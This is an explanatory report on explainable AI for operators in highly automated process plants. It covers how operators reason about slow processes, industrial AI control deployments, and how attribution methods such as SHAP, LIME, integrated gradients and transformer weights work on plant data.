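# Human factors and domain knowledge in explainable AI for highly automated process industries

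## What do operators decide in an automated plant, and where does AI come in?

Process industries turn materials into products by recipe or formula, in continuous flows or in batches. They include refineries, chemical plants, pulp mills, smelters, cement works and much of food production, but not factories that assemble parts. The plants run mostly automatically, and a small crew decides what to do when the process drifts, changes over or fails. Companies increasingly give these crews AI models that detect faults, predict trouble and recommend settings.

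Many of the most accurate models are opaque. A neural network may warn that a column is about to foam without showing which of several hundred signals led to the warning. Explainable AI (XAI) methods show a person why a model gave an output, either by using a model simple enough to read or by analysing an opaque one afterwards. Explanations alone have not been enough to make operators trust the software, use it and decide better, as developers had hoped. Much of the difficulty lies in how operators work and what they already know about their plant.

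### The layers of control

The regulatory loop is the lowest level of automation in the plant. A sensor measures one quantity, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The loop repeats this about every second, and a large plant has hundreds or thousands of loops. A distributed control system (DCS) connects the loops to each other and to the screens in the control room. An operator there watches one section of the plant for a shift, answers alarms and changes set points.

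Some plants run model predictive control (MPC) on top of the loops. A single loop reacts to an error in one variable, whereas MPC uses a model of how several valves and set points affect several outputs. It predicts future outputs, computes the series of moves that best keeps them within limits, makes the first move, and then repeats the process with new measurements. In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz describe MPC as taking over part of the operator's mental work, while the operator still supervises it.

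An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance, and it means that someone should act. If the operators cannot bring the plant back under control, a safety system shuts the process down automatically.

This leaves the operator with the decisions that nobody has turned into rules. The operator has to decide whether a drifting temperature is a real change in the column or a failing sensor, whether to correct now or wait for the laboratory sample, and whether to cut the feed, call maintenance or take MPC out of service. Borghesan and colleagues find that today's automation cannot handle most abnormal events without an operator, who must then choose a course of action in limited time and with incomplete information. Some of that information comes from field operators, who walk the plant, take samples and notice leaks or noises that no instrument records.

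### Acting before the result shows

Process equipment is slow, and the slowness shapes every one of these decisions. When an operator makes a step change, such as opening a steam valve a little further, many processes respond roughly along the curve

y(t) = K(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here y(t) is the change after time t, K is the total change the step eventually causes, and τ is the time constant. At t = τ the bracket equals 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, so the time constant is the time the process takes to complete about 63% of its response.

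Suppose an operator wants to raise the temperature of a column by 10 degrees. The column has a time constant of two hours, so a move of the right size raises the temperature by only 2.2 degrees after half an hour, 6.3 after two hours and 9.5 after six. If the operator looks at the screen after half an hour, decides that the move was too small and repeats it, the temperature will be up by almost 19 degrees six hours after the first move and still climbing towards 20, even though both moves looked sensible on the screen. Real plants are usually harder to control than this calculation suggests, because material also has to travel through pipes and vessels before anything changes.

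Operators therefore work from a prediction, whether or not a computer supplies one. The delay also makes advice hard to judge. Six hours is most of an eight-hour shift, and by then the feed, the weather and the operator's other actions have also affected the same temperature. An operator who follows a recommendation may never know for certain whether it was good. And when an explanation points to a sensor's current value, the cause may be something that happened before the shift began.

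### Where automation is thinnest

Plants run with a high degree of autonomy when production is stable but offer very little support during start-ups, shutdowns, transitions and upsets. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) call this situation contradictory in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*. They take the observation from earlier work at ABB, the automation supplier that employs most of them. That work, *The autonomous industrial plant* by Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020), grades plants on six levels from no autonomy to full autonomy, much like the scale for self-driving cars. A single plant can move from high to low on such a scale within a day as its operating conditions change.

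Start-ups often need manual control, mostly for technical reasons. Engineers tune controllers and fit MPC models around the conditions in which the plant normally runs. During a start-up, vessels are empty, flows are close to zero and valves sit near the ends of their travel, so the fitted relationships no longer hold. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), notes that many plants need manual operation during start-up, and that a continuous plant may start so rarely that its staff have little practice. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) also told plants restarting after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 that many automatic systems run under manual control during start-up.

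It is not certain how much more dangerous these periods are than normal operation. In a digest on start-ups and shutdowns, the CSB repeats an industry estimate that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, but that estimate goes back to loss data published in 1992. Among 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, AIChE counted only three that happened during start-up of continuous equipment, although those three killed 22 people. Continuous plants spend very little of their lives starting up, so three in 38 is probably still disproportionately many.

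One case in the CSB digest is directly relevant to new software. In August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two people. The unit was restarting after a long outage in which the company had upgraded the control system. Investigators found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new DCS. The operators therefore had to learn the system during the restart, when their work was most demanding.

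More automation does not by itself solve the problem. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, argue that people in a highly automated plant may step in only after the automatic controls have failed. AI models that learn from plant records have a similar limitation because the records cover years of steady operation but only a handful of upsets.

### What the AI models do, and for whom

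Kotriwala and colleagues list five common uses of AI in plant operations. Where the underlying studies did not name the users, the researchers supplied this information from their own industrial projects.

| Task | What the model supplies | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Process monitoring | A warning that the process is behaving unusually | Operators, process engineers, automation engineers |
| Fault diagnosis | A likely cause for a problem | Process, automation and maintenance engineers, operators |
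| Event prediction | A warning of a specific event, such as foaming or flaring | Operators |
| Soft sensors | An estimate of a property that no instrument measures directly or continuously | Operators |
| Predictive maintenance | An estimate of when equipment will fail | Maintenance engineers, schedulers, operators |

Forecasting is closely related to event prediction. The model predicts how a quantity, such as a temperature or a product quality, will change over the coming minutes or hours, and the user judges whether the forecast indicates a problem.

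The same AI output goes to people who differ in expertise and in how quickly they must act. According to Kotriwala and colleagues, process and automation engineers have a strong theoretical background and mostly deal with quality or efficiency problems that unfold over a longer time. They can compare a diagnosis with historical data and come back to it the next day. Operators have to respond quickly to keep the plant safe, and their knowledge depends heavily on how long they have worked in that particular plant, so an experienced operator and a new one are almost different users. An operator wants to know whether a pump will keep running through the night, while a maintenance engineer wants to know about failures early enough to plan the work and usually has the expertise to tell whether the model is right.

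Borghesan and colleagues, however, judge that the reaction speed of control room operators is usually not critical, and that even a slow remote connection would do. This is consistent with operators having to decide quickly if "quickly" means within minutes, which is longer than a driver has but much less than an engineer with a spreadsheet. During those minutes the operator may also be answering alarms and talking on the radio, which leaves little attention for reading why a model reached its conclusion.

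### Advice and closed loops in 2025 and 2026

Most AI in plants is decision support, in which software predicts, diagnoses or recommends and a person decides. In November 2026 the German chemical company Evonik described one such system, COMPAS, in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, so Evonik's engineers built a physical simulation of the process, checked it against plant data, ran more than a million operating scenarios through it and trained fast AI models on the results. COMPAS reads current process data and within seconds shows a recommendation for running the plant on a dashboard. The operator decides whether to follow it. Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

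Elsewhere the AI moves the valves itself, which engineers call closing the loop. The most advanced publicly known example is at the Japanese refiner ENEOS. Preferred Networks (2023), the AI company that developed the system with ENEOS, reports that continuous AI operation began in January 2023 on a unit at the Kawasaki refinery that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A year later the two companies added the crude distillation unit, where a refinery makes its first separation of the oil. ENEOS (2024) reports that the system there monitors 24 key factors in a unit with 930 sensors, adjusts 13 valves at the same time, and keeps controlling the unit while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another. A crude switch is a transition, traditionally handled by a skilled operator. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated company page,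 lists both units as in regular operation.

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation supplier, uses reinforcement learning, in which software finds a control strategy by trial and error. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, a chemical producer, had formally adopted the method for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions in place. First results show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less use of power, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Scheuermann (2026) reports in a trade article that an AI has run a batch production line at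 Covestro's site in Dormagen, Germany, since mid-2024.

In the most ambitious project, at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, Honeywell has tested AI agents that detect abnormal situations and respond to them on the operator's behalf. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge* (2026) quotes a Honeywell executive saying that the product brings autonomous control rooms into production. Borouge more cautiously calls the work a proof of concept and is still assessing where to extend it. The trials ran in live production, and Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* reports gains of "up to" 20% in efficiency and 15% in operating costs. These are maximum figures, so the typical gains are unclear.

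According to Indian Chemical News, Honeywell also says that early pilots predicted abnormal events five to ten minutes before the alarm. That much warning is valuable for a fast disturbance. But in a process with a two-hour time constant, a correction made ten minutes before the alarm would have had about 8% of its full effect when the alarm sounded. The operator would also need part of that time to decide whether to believe the prediction.

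Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell or run the systems, and they measure steam, power and stability, with little information about the people in the control room. Even Yokogawa's drop in manual interventions could mean that operators have confidence in the controller, that the process needs fewer corrections, or that operators are watching less closely. These units also do not make a whole plant autonomous. In *From automated to autonomous process operations*, Baldea, Georgiou and colleagues treat the fully autonomous chemical plant as something the industry has yet to achieve.

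Government agencies are more cautious about AI than vendors are. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. The agencies advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, though assistants built on such models are now entering control rooms in an advisory role.

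In their guidance, CISA and its partners recommend XAI as a way for staff to understand and check a model's output. But they also note that existing XAI tools mainly serve AI developers, and they call it "an open question" whether these tools would be adequate in a plant.

### Explanation, trust, reliance and acceptance

Writers on explainable AI often conflate several goals that an adequate explanation should achieve. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, borrows a definition in which an explanation must be an accurate proxy for the model and understandable to a person. Researchers call this accuracy faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation describes what the model actually computed. Plausibility is a further property, meaning how well the explanation fits what the person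 already believes about the process. For example, an explanation that attributes a problem to a valve operators often complain about is highly plausible, but it may be unrelated to the model's calculation.

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. It is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or ignores the system's advice, and an observer can count how often they do each. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong. Acceptance is the willingness to adopt a system in daily work and keep using it, which only shows over months.

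In a control room, operators' trust in a tool can easily differ from their reliance on it. An operator who distrusts a soft sensor may still follow it because the laboratory result is two hours away. Another might think well of a prediction tool but never open it because it runs on a separate screen. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire after an explanation therefore don't establish that operators' decisions changed or improved.

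The EXPLAIN Project lists trust, usability and adoption as separate obstacles, but at first attributes all three to a lack of transparency. It later concludes that trust also depends on whether people keep control over the AI and whether the tool proves useful in their daily tasks over the long term, neither of which even a clear explanation can provide.

### Five theses from 2021

Kotriwala and colleagues made many of these points in a 2021 paper, before there was much evidence from plants. The paper presents its argument as five theses, and its authors include a mathematician from Clausthal University of Technology as well as the ABB researchers.

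They begin by claiming that explainability is critical because the industry is wary of risk. They expect operators to lose confidence in unexplained machine learning and switch it off, as operators are known to do with MPC. The comparison is suggestive but proves less than it seems to, because operators switch off MPC even though it contains an explicit process model that engineers can inspect. Having such a model in the system evidently does not help the operator at the screen.

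Their second thesis is that operators need local explanations, which give the reasons for a single prediction, more than global ones, which describe how the model behaves in general. They argue this because operators have little time and because they expected machine learning in most cases to advise operators rather than control the process directly. The units at Kawasaki and Fadhili are now exceptions. An operator who supervises an AI controller has to judge whether to leave it in charge for the next few hours, and for that, knowing generally where the controller works well may be more useful than knowing why it last moved a valve.

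The choice of explanation method comes third, and the authors relate it to how long the computer takes to produce the explanation and how long the user takes to understand it. They knew of only one XAI publication that had measured the user's time. They also consider whether users should see or hear the explanation. People can sometimes divide their attention better between sight and hearing than between two visual sources, so another chart may be the wrong format for someone who is already watching several screens.

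Fourth, explanations should adapt to the user and the situation, such as by starting with a simple statement and letting the user ask for more. But the paper notes that in an earlier experiment, people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. As an alternative, it suggests that the system choose the type and detail of explanation to suit the user's context, without asking the user to explore.

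The fifth thesis puts domain experts and their knowledge at the centre. Because these experts are responsible for safe production, they should be able to correct and modify the AI as well as read its explanations. The authors add that this exchange could help record what experienced staff know and pass it on to newcomers.

Kotriwala and colleagues called their claims "theses" because the claims still needed empirical validation. The paper is based on the literature and the authors' experience in industrial projects, and it contains no experiment or data from operators. It also cites work from other fields in which explanations had no effect on people's decisions, which is in tension with its first thesis.

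The paper's main recommendation was to study XAI together with domain knowledge and human factors, the discipline concerned with how people perceive, decide and work with equipment, rather than as a problem of algorithms alone. An example from the paper shows why. Some popular explanation methods change a model's inputs one at a time and record how the output changes. Pressure, temperature and flow in a plant depend on one another, so this can produce combinations that could never occur, and the authors could not say how far that undermines the result. A process engineer with a free afternoon might notice the impossible state behind an explanation, but finding out whether an operator would notice it during an upset requires studying people, not just improving the algorithm.

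## How do experienced operators work out what the process is doing?

In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied how operators at two nuclear power plants kept track of the plant in normal operation. They found that monitoring a stable plant is much busier than the vigilance task researchers used to assume it was, in which a person waits for a rare signal against a quiet background. A companion paper, *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, reports that the fieldwork covered 27 operators and more than 200 hours of observation and interviews.

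As Su and Yurcik (2005) summarise in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, operators monitored the process against a noisy background, because some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working badly or under repair. The alarm system did not account for context, so the same alarm could sound for a failed component and for one that a technician was repairing. Operators who saw an odd reading had to work out whether it came from the process, the instrument or the maintenance work. They found much of the answer away from the screens, in the handover from the previous shift, the logs, conversations with colleagues out in the plant and their own walks through it.

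Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*, which looks at two Canadian plants, describes monitoring as problem solving. One plant had an old control room with almost nothing but hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had a newer room with slightly more computers. In both, operators adapted the interface to the problem they were working on. They suppressed meaningless changes, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not provided. For example, an operator filling a tank might set an adjustable alarm to the level at which someone has to close the valve, using the alarm as a reminder rather than a warning.

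Operators did this in two quite different control rooms, so one bad interface is unlikely to be the reason. However, nuclear operators have more written procedures than operators in most of the process industry, and the study predates machine learning in control rooms. If its findings hold elsewhere, an AI warning would be one more among the many signals that operators already sort using what they know about the day's repairs and faulty sensors. A model without that information may treat a broken thermometer's reading as a real change in the process.

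### Skill, rule and knowledge

In a well-known 1983 paper, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour according to how much thought they take. At the skill-based level, people act smoothly with little conscious attention, as when an operator nudges a valve by hand to keep the liquid in a tank at a steady height. At the rule-based level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a rule they have learned or read, such as switching to the spare filter when the pressure difference across the filter climbs.

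Operators work at the knowledge-based level when no rule they know fits the situation. Suppose the spare filter also clogs within an hour. The operator now has to find out where the solids are coming from, and may work out that an upstream cooler is running so cold that the product crystallises. This reasoning is slow and tiring, and it requires a mental model of how the process behaves. A detailed explanation is probably most useful here, because an operator following a familiar routine has no question for it to answer.

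The British psychologist James Reason later built a classification of human error on these levels. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, used it to classify errors in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, so the errors are more useful as examples of the levels than as evidence about experienced operators. One participant tried to close a window and pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same blue. Reason would call that a slip, an error in carrying out a correct intention. Other participants could not tell what effect their actions were having, concluded that they had failed and replaced the recommended steps with others, sometimes incorrect ones. The operator of a slow column who repeats a steam adjustment after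 half an hour makes much the same mistake.

### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

Textbook decision theory describes a person who lists the options and picks the one with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the plant is in state s, u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state, and the sum is over all states. If a column may be foaming, the operator would score three actions (cutting the steam, cutting the feed and adding an antifoam agent) under every possible cause, then compare the totals.

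In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom decided by comparing options. In his model of recognition-primed decision making, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which cues to watch and what action is typical. They imagine carrying out that action and do it if it seems to work. Otherwise, they adjust it or consider the next one that comes to mind. For example, an operator might recognise early foaming from a rising pressure difference and an erratic level, and think of cutting the steam. After picturing the unit downstream losing its feed, the operator might settle on a smaller cut, without ranking it against other options.

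Klein and Rasmussen both treat weighing options as the exception in expert work. Klein's model explains how experts make fast, good decisions in familiar situations, while Rasmussen's knowledge-based level covers events that nobody has seen before, where recognition can mislead because a new fault looks like an old one. If Klein is right, a screen that ranks five actions by probability helps with a comparison that most operators don't make. They might benefit more from seeing which readings don't fit the situation they think they have recognised.

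Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, argues that the better-known models of this kind fit control rooms poorly because they neglect written procedures. In a nuclear emergency, the crew opens the emergency procedures immediately and follows them until the reactor is safe. Massaiu describes crews switching between "narrowing", in which they look only for what the procedure asks for, and "holistic view", in which they search the panels, talk to each other and interpret the plant as a whole. Problems arise when a crew needs the holistic view but fails to form it and goes back to following the steps literally.

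Massaiu and a colleague tested the model on 74 critical decisions by four crews in simulated tube ruptures, in which water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam circuit. When a crew moved to a wrong procedure, it was almost always stuck in narrowing and had only loose written guidance. The researchers chose the four crews that had the most difficulties, so the analysis cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. The results suggest that the timing of an explanation matters, because a crew looking only for what the procedure names will probably not read it.

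Operators cannot always say what they recognised, so interviews will miss some of what an expert uses. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched simulated faults in a nuclear training simulator in the year after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. One operator kept moving to the reactor displays, and the observers could not see what prompted this. When they asked, they got only vague, general comments.

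Operators can describe more than how the equipment works. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* reports on a field study by Klein and his colleagues with eight petrochemical operators. The researchers first defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. After the study, they added how the system fails, which workarounds exist and what is confusing about it. A model trained on sensor data may capture some of how a system works and fails, but workarounds often exist only in the crew's memory.

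### The two-step search at Swedish pulp mills

Operators can recognise what a process is doing more deliberately when the process is slow. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ten control room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2023, the researchers interviewed and observed each operator for an hour in the control room during a shift.

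The study focused on the stage where a mill removes lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. The Kappa number indicates how much lignin is left in the pulp. Operators typically aim for 30, with some tolerance, and also have to keep the pulp flowing at a rate the rest of the plant can handle. When the process becomes unstable, they need to predict whether Kappa will stay within the desired range and, if it won't, decide what to adjust.

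Experienced operators start by picking the variables related to Kappa, plotting them together in one graph and looking at how they have moved recently, up to eight hours back. If one of them deviates obviously, it is the likely cause.

Eight hours also makes physical sense for a process with a two-hour time constant, because a step change has had 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%, of its effect by then. A drift that is only now appearing therefore most likely began within those eight hours, unless the material takes many hours to travel through the equipment.

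If the chart shows no clear cause, operators keep the same variables on the screen and go back weeks, months or even a year to find a period when the curves looked similar. They then check what the crew did and how the process responded. Operators also do this when nothing is wrong, to find ways of running the process better.

The search through history resembles Klein's recognition, except that the plant's data archive supplements the operator's memory. It can go wrong in similar ways, since two episodes with similar curves may have different causes, and an adjustment that preceded a recovery may not have produced it. The researchers recorded how operators search but not how often they find the right cause. They studied only ten people at two mills, so operators of refineries or smelters may work differently. The findings were still specific enough for the team to design a prototype that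 finds similar past episodes automatically.

### Causes, and what the sensors leave out

An operator who plots four variables to understand a fifth already believes that the four affect it. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, saw the same causal reasoning when they tested a forecasting tool with eight operators from a copper mining company and six from a pulp producer. To understand why the main process variable was rising or falling, operators used their knowledge of the process to look for sensor patterns that could have caused the change. The sessions took place in a separate room for safety, so they show how operators reason when nothing else needs their attention.

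*Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* explains why causal reasoning is difficult in a plant. The variables are coupled and change at different rates, and operators have to imagine this behaviour to time their actions well. They also see only numbers and symbols, from which they have to build a mental picture of equipment they cannot see inside.

Operators work out what the process is doing partly from documents. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) lists piping and instrumentation diagrams, control logic, procedures, simulation models and alarm logs among what operators use to handle faults. A piping diagram shows that a cooler feeds a filter, but not that the cooler's valve sticks in cold weather, which an operator learns by working at the plant.

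Sensors do not measure everything that affects the process. A week of rain, for example, might bring wetter wood chips to the mill without changing any curve on the chart. When Zhang and colleagues showed five operators past episodes that resembled a present one, the operators wanted more context before they would accept the comparison. The researchers concluded that each episode should come with its date, its data source (process sensor or laboratory) and any relevant outside influences.

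Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that operators' strategies and experience may vary so widely within a single crew that a generic interface would be hard to design. They also found that existing control systems had shaped how operators worked. Operators plot several variables in one chart partly to think about causes and partly because the software makes it easy, so a new tool that copies this habit may also copy the old software's limits.

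### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking avoids the problem of experts who cannot say what they noticed, because it records where they look. In the studies that Shahab and colleagues reviewed in 2025, expert operators paid more attention than novices to the critical areas of the display. Researchers can measure how widely someone's attention is spread with gaze entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i of the screen. A person who looks equally often at eight areas scores 3 bits, while one who gives 70% of their looks to one area and 10% to each of three others scores about 1.4. Measures of this kind have distinguished experts from novices in experiments on simulated processes. But a low score does not prove expertise, because someone who stares at the wrong variable also scores low.

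In one eye-tracking study in the review, operators struggled to follow trends over time, which Shahab and colleagues take as a sign that they did not fully understand what their control actions would do. The pulp-mill study found that trend charts are operators' main tool, but it did not measure whether operators read them correctly, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Another study in the review recorded operators' brain activity during training and found that their mental workload fell as they came to understand the process, which suggests that understanding makes the work easier.

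The most recent work mainly develops ways to measure operators' thinking and use the measurements. *Performance monitoring of chemical plant field operators through eye gaze tracking* (Suresh, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2025) tracks field operators' gaze because the usual assessments cover their actions but not how they take in information. *A Visual Attention Analysis Method for Industrial Patrol Inspection* (2026) combines eye tracking with deep learning for similar inspection rounds. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines using data on operators' behaviour to predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm.

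*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) proposes to manage alarms according to what the operator is already attending to. An eye tracker can detect this without a busy operator having to talk or click. The proposal depends on the eye–mind hypothesis that people think about what they are looking at. This is reasonable for an operator reading an alarm list, but less so for one who looks at a temperature while remembering last week's repair.

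### The questions operators ask

The problems that operators at the pulp mills described amount to two questions: will the process stay in range, and what should they change? The operators also look back over eight hours to find out what is causing the drift, and search the archive to find out whether it has happened before.

| Question | How operators answer it now | What the sensor data may leave out |
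|---|---|---|
| Will it stay in range? | They extend the trend in their heads, allowing for delay | Planned changes in feed or production |
| What is causing this? | They plot related variables over the last hours | Repairs and faulty instruments |
| What should I change? | They imagine the effect of a move, or reuse one that worked | Workarounds, and limits in neighbouring units |
| Has this happened before? | They look for similar curves up to a year back | Raw material, weather and the reasons for earlier actions |

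Operators don't always ask the questions in this order. In an upset they may cut the feed to gain time and look for the cause afterwards, but when the process drifts slowly they may have hours to try to find it before they change anything.

All four questions are about the plant. Most of the ten Swedish operators had no previous knowledge of how machine learning models work, and they did not need it for their search. When they must decide whether to believe a model's output, they have reason to ask why the model gave it, but they are still trying to find out something about the process. A forecast addresses the first question directly. A list of the sensors that influenced the forecast answers the second only if those sensors also show what is causing the process to change.

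## What do explanation methods compute from plant data?

A feature importance method scores each sensor by how much it contributed to a model's output. It does this by changing or removing the model's inputs, or by reading numbers from inside the model, so it examines the model's calculation rather than the plant itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, a review, finds that SHAP and other feature importance methods are the most widely used in industrial fault diagnosis. Fewer applications use the older method LIME, partly because of concerns about how well it scales to large problems.

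### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The players here are the sensors, and the payment is the difference between the present forecast and the model's usual forecast. The score of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

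M is the number of sensors, S is a group of sensors that leaves out i, and the sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The value v(S) is the model's average forecast given only the readings in S, so the second bracket is the change in the forecast when sensor i's reading joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the group S comes before i. A sensor's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the forecast, over every possible order of revealing the readings one by one, when the method reveals that sensor's reading. The sensors' scores add up to the forecast minus the usual forecast.

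Computing this exactly is infeasible for most plant models. With 52 sensors, there are 2⁵² groups, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Programs therefore sample some of the groups or simplify the sum. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a version whose computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of exponentially. Because of sampling, several attribution methods can give slightly different scores when an engineer runs them twice on the same input, as *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) points out.

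Computing v(S) is the harder problem. A neural network that takes 52 readings cannot run on only three, so the method has to fill in the other 49, and the formula does not specify how.

### Two sensors that always move together

An invented example shows how much an explanation depends on how values are filled in. A model forecasts a quality value as 30 + 4a, where a is a sensor reading. A second sensor reading, b, is also an input but does not affect the forecast. In the plant's records, a and b always move together. Both usually read 0 but now read 1, so the forecast is 34.

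| Known readings | Forecast if the method fills in the other sensor's usual value | Forecast if the method fills it in from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| a only | 34 | 34 |
| b only | 30 | 34 |
| a and b | 34 | 34 |

With two sensors, the method averages over only two orders. If it replaces absent readings independently, a adds 4 in either order and b adds nothing, so a gets 4 and b gets 0. If it uses the correlation, either reading gives the same information, so whichever sensor comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. Each sensor then gets an average of 2.

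Both calculations are correct. The first describes the model's formula, which does not use b, and the second describes how much information each reading gives about the forecast. If a screen lists "contribution of sensor b" without naming the calculation, the reader has to guess which one was used.

Neither explanation shows what turning a valve would do, because two plants with identical records, models and scores can respond differently. In one plant, b is a steam flow and a is a temperature that the steam raises. Closing the steam valve will lower b, then a, and then the forecast, although the first explanation gives b no credit. In the other plant, a change in the feed changes both a and b, and b has no effect on a. Adjusting b alone will leave the forecast at 34, although the second explanation gives b half the credit.

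### Local surrogates and gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a complicated model by imitating it near one case. It makes many altered copies of the present readings, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. In symbols, it looks for the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − w₀ − Σ wⱼ zⱼ ]²

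where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The coefficients are the explanation, and the simple formula is called a local surrogate.

In the invented example, copies that vary a and b independently give coefficients of 4 and 0. If the copies come from the plant's own records, in which a always equals b, any two coefficients that add up to 4 fit equally well, such as 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. A further rule, such as a preference for small coefficients, then determines which pair the user sees.

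A window of plant data with 50 readings from each of 52 sensors holds 2,600 numbers, so a surrogate that treats each one separately needs 2,600 coefficients. Kotriwala and colleagues cite evidence that LIME performs poorly on time series, and they suspect that the large number of inputs and the linear formula are the causes.

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, where a program can compute the slope of the output with respect to every input. It moves in small steps from a baseline x′ to the present readings x and adds up the slopes on the way:

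IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the invented model, the slope with respect to a is 4 everywhere, so a gets (1 − 0) × 4 = 4 and b gets 0.

The baseline matters as much as the method. Suppose a mill makes two grades of product, and input a normally reads 0 for the first grade and 1 for the second. Then a contributes 4 to the forecast when measured from the first grade's normal state, but nothing when measured from the second's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces many disagreements between them to choices that users rarely see: the baseline, the path from it, how the inputs are altered, and what it means for an input to be "present".

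### Weights inside a Temporal Fusion Transformer

Some models produce importance scores as part of the forecast itself. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a forecasting network that Lim and colleagues published in 2021, does this in two places. At each time step, a small network inside it gives every variable j a number gⱼ and turns the numbers into weights:

vⱼ = exp(gⱼ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The TFT multiplies each variable's processed signal by its weight, adds the results and passes on only this mixture. A later attention layer uses the same kind of formula to weight the time steps in the window. The variable weights thus indicate which sensors the mixture draws on, and the attention weights indicate which time steps the attention layer draws on.

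These numbers require no extra computation and no altered inputs, so they avoid the problem of impossible signals. However, a weight has no sign, so a sensor with a 30% weight may be pushing the forecast up or down. Later layers may amplify a signal with a small weight or cancel one with a large weight. When two sensors carry the same information, two training runs can divide the weight between them differently and forecast equally well. The attention weights are also less precise in time than they look. An earlier layer has already blended each time step with the ones before it, so high attention to ten o'clock may reflect something that happened at nine.

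After visiting Swedish pulp mills, Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that uses a temporal fusion transformer (TFT) to forecast the Kappa number from a digester's sensors. The prototype's screen lists the variable weights as percentages next to a set of counterfactual examples.

### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation method searches for inputs that would have produced the output the user would have preferred. Zhang and colleagues borrowed from two published techniques that search in very different ways.

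CoMTE explains models that classify multivariate time series, for example as "normal" or "anomalous". It searches the training data for a similar case that the model puts in the desired class, using a k-d tree, which divides the cases into regions, to avoid comparing them all. It then copies sensor curves from that case into the present one, choosing at each step the curve that most helps move the model's output towards the desired class, until the model assigns that class, and gives the copied sensors as the explanation.

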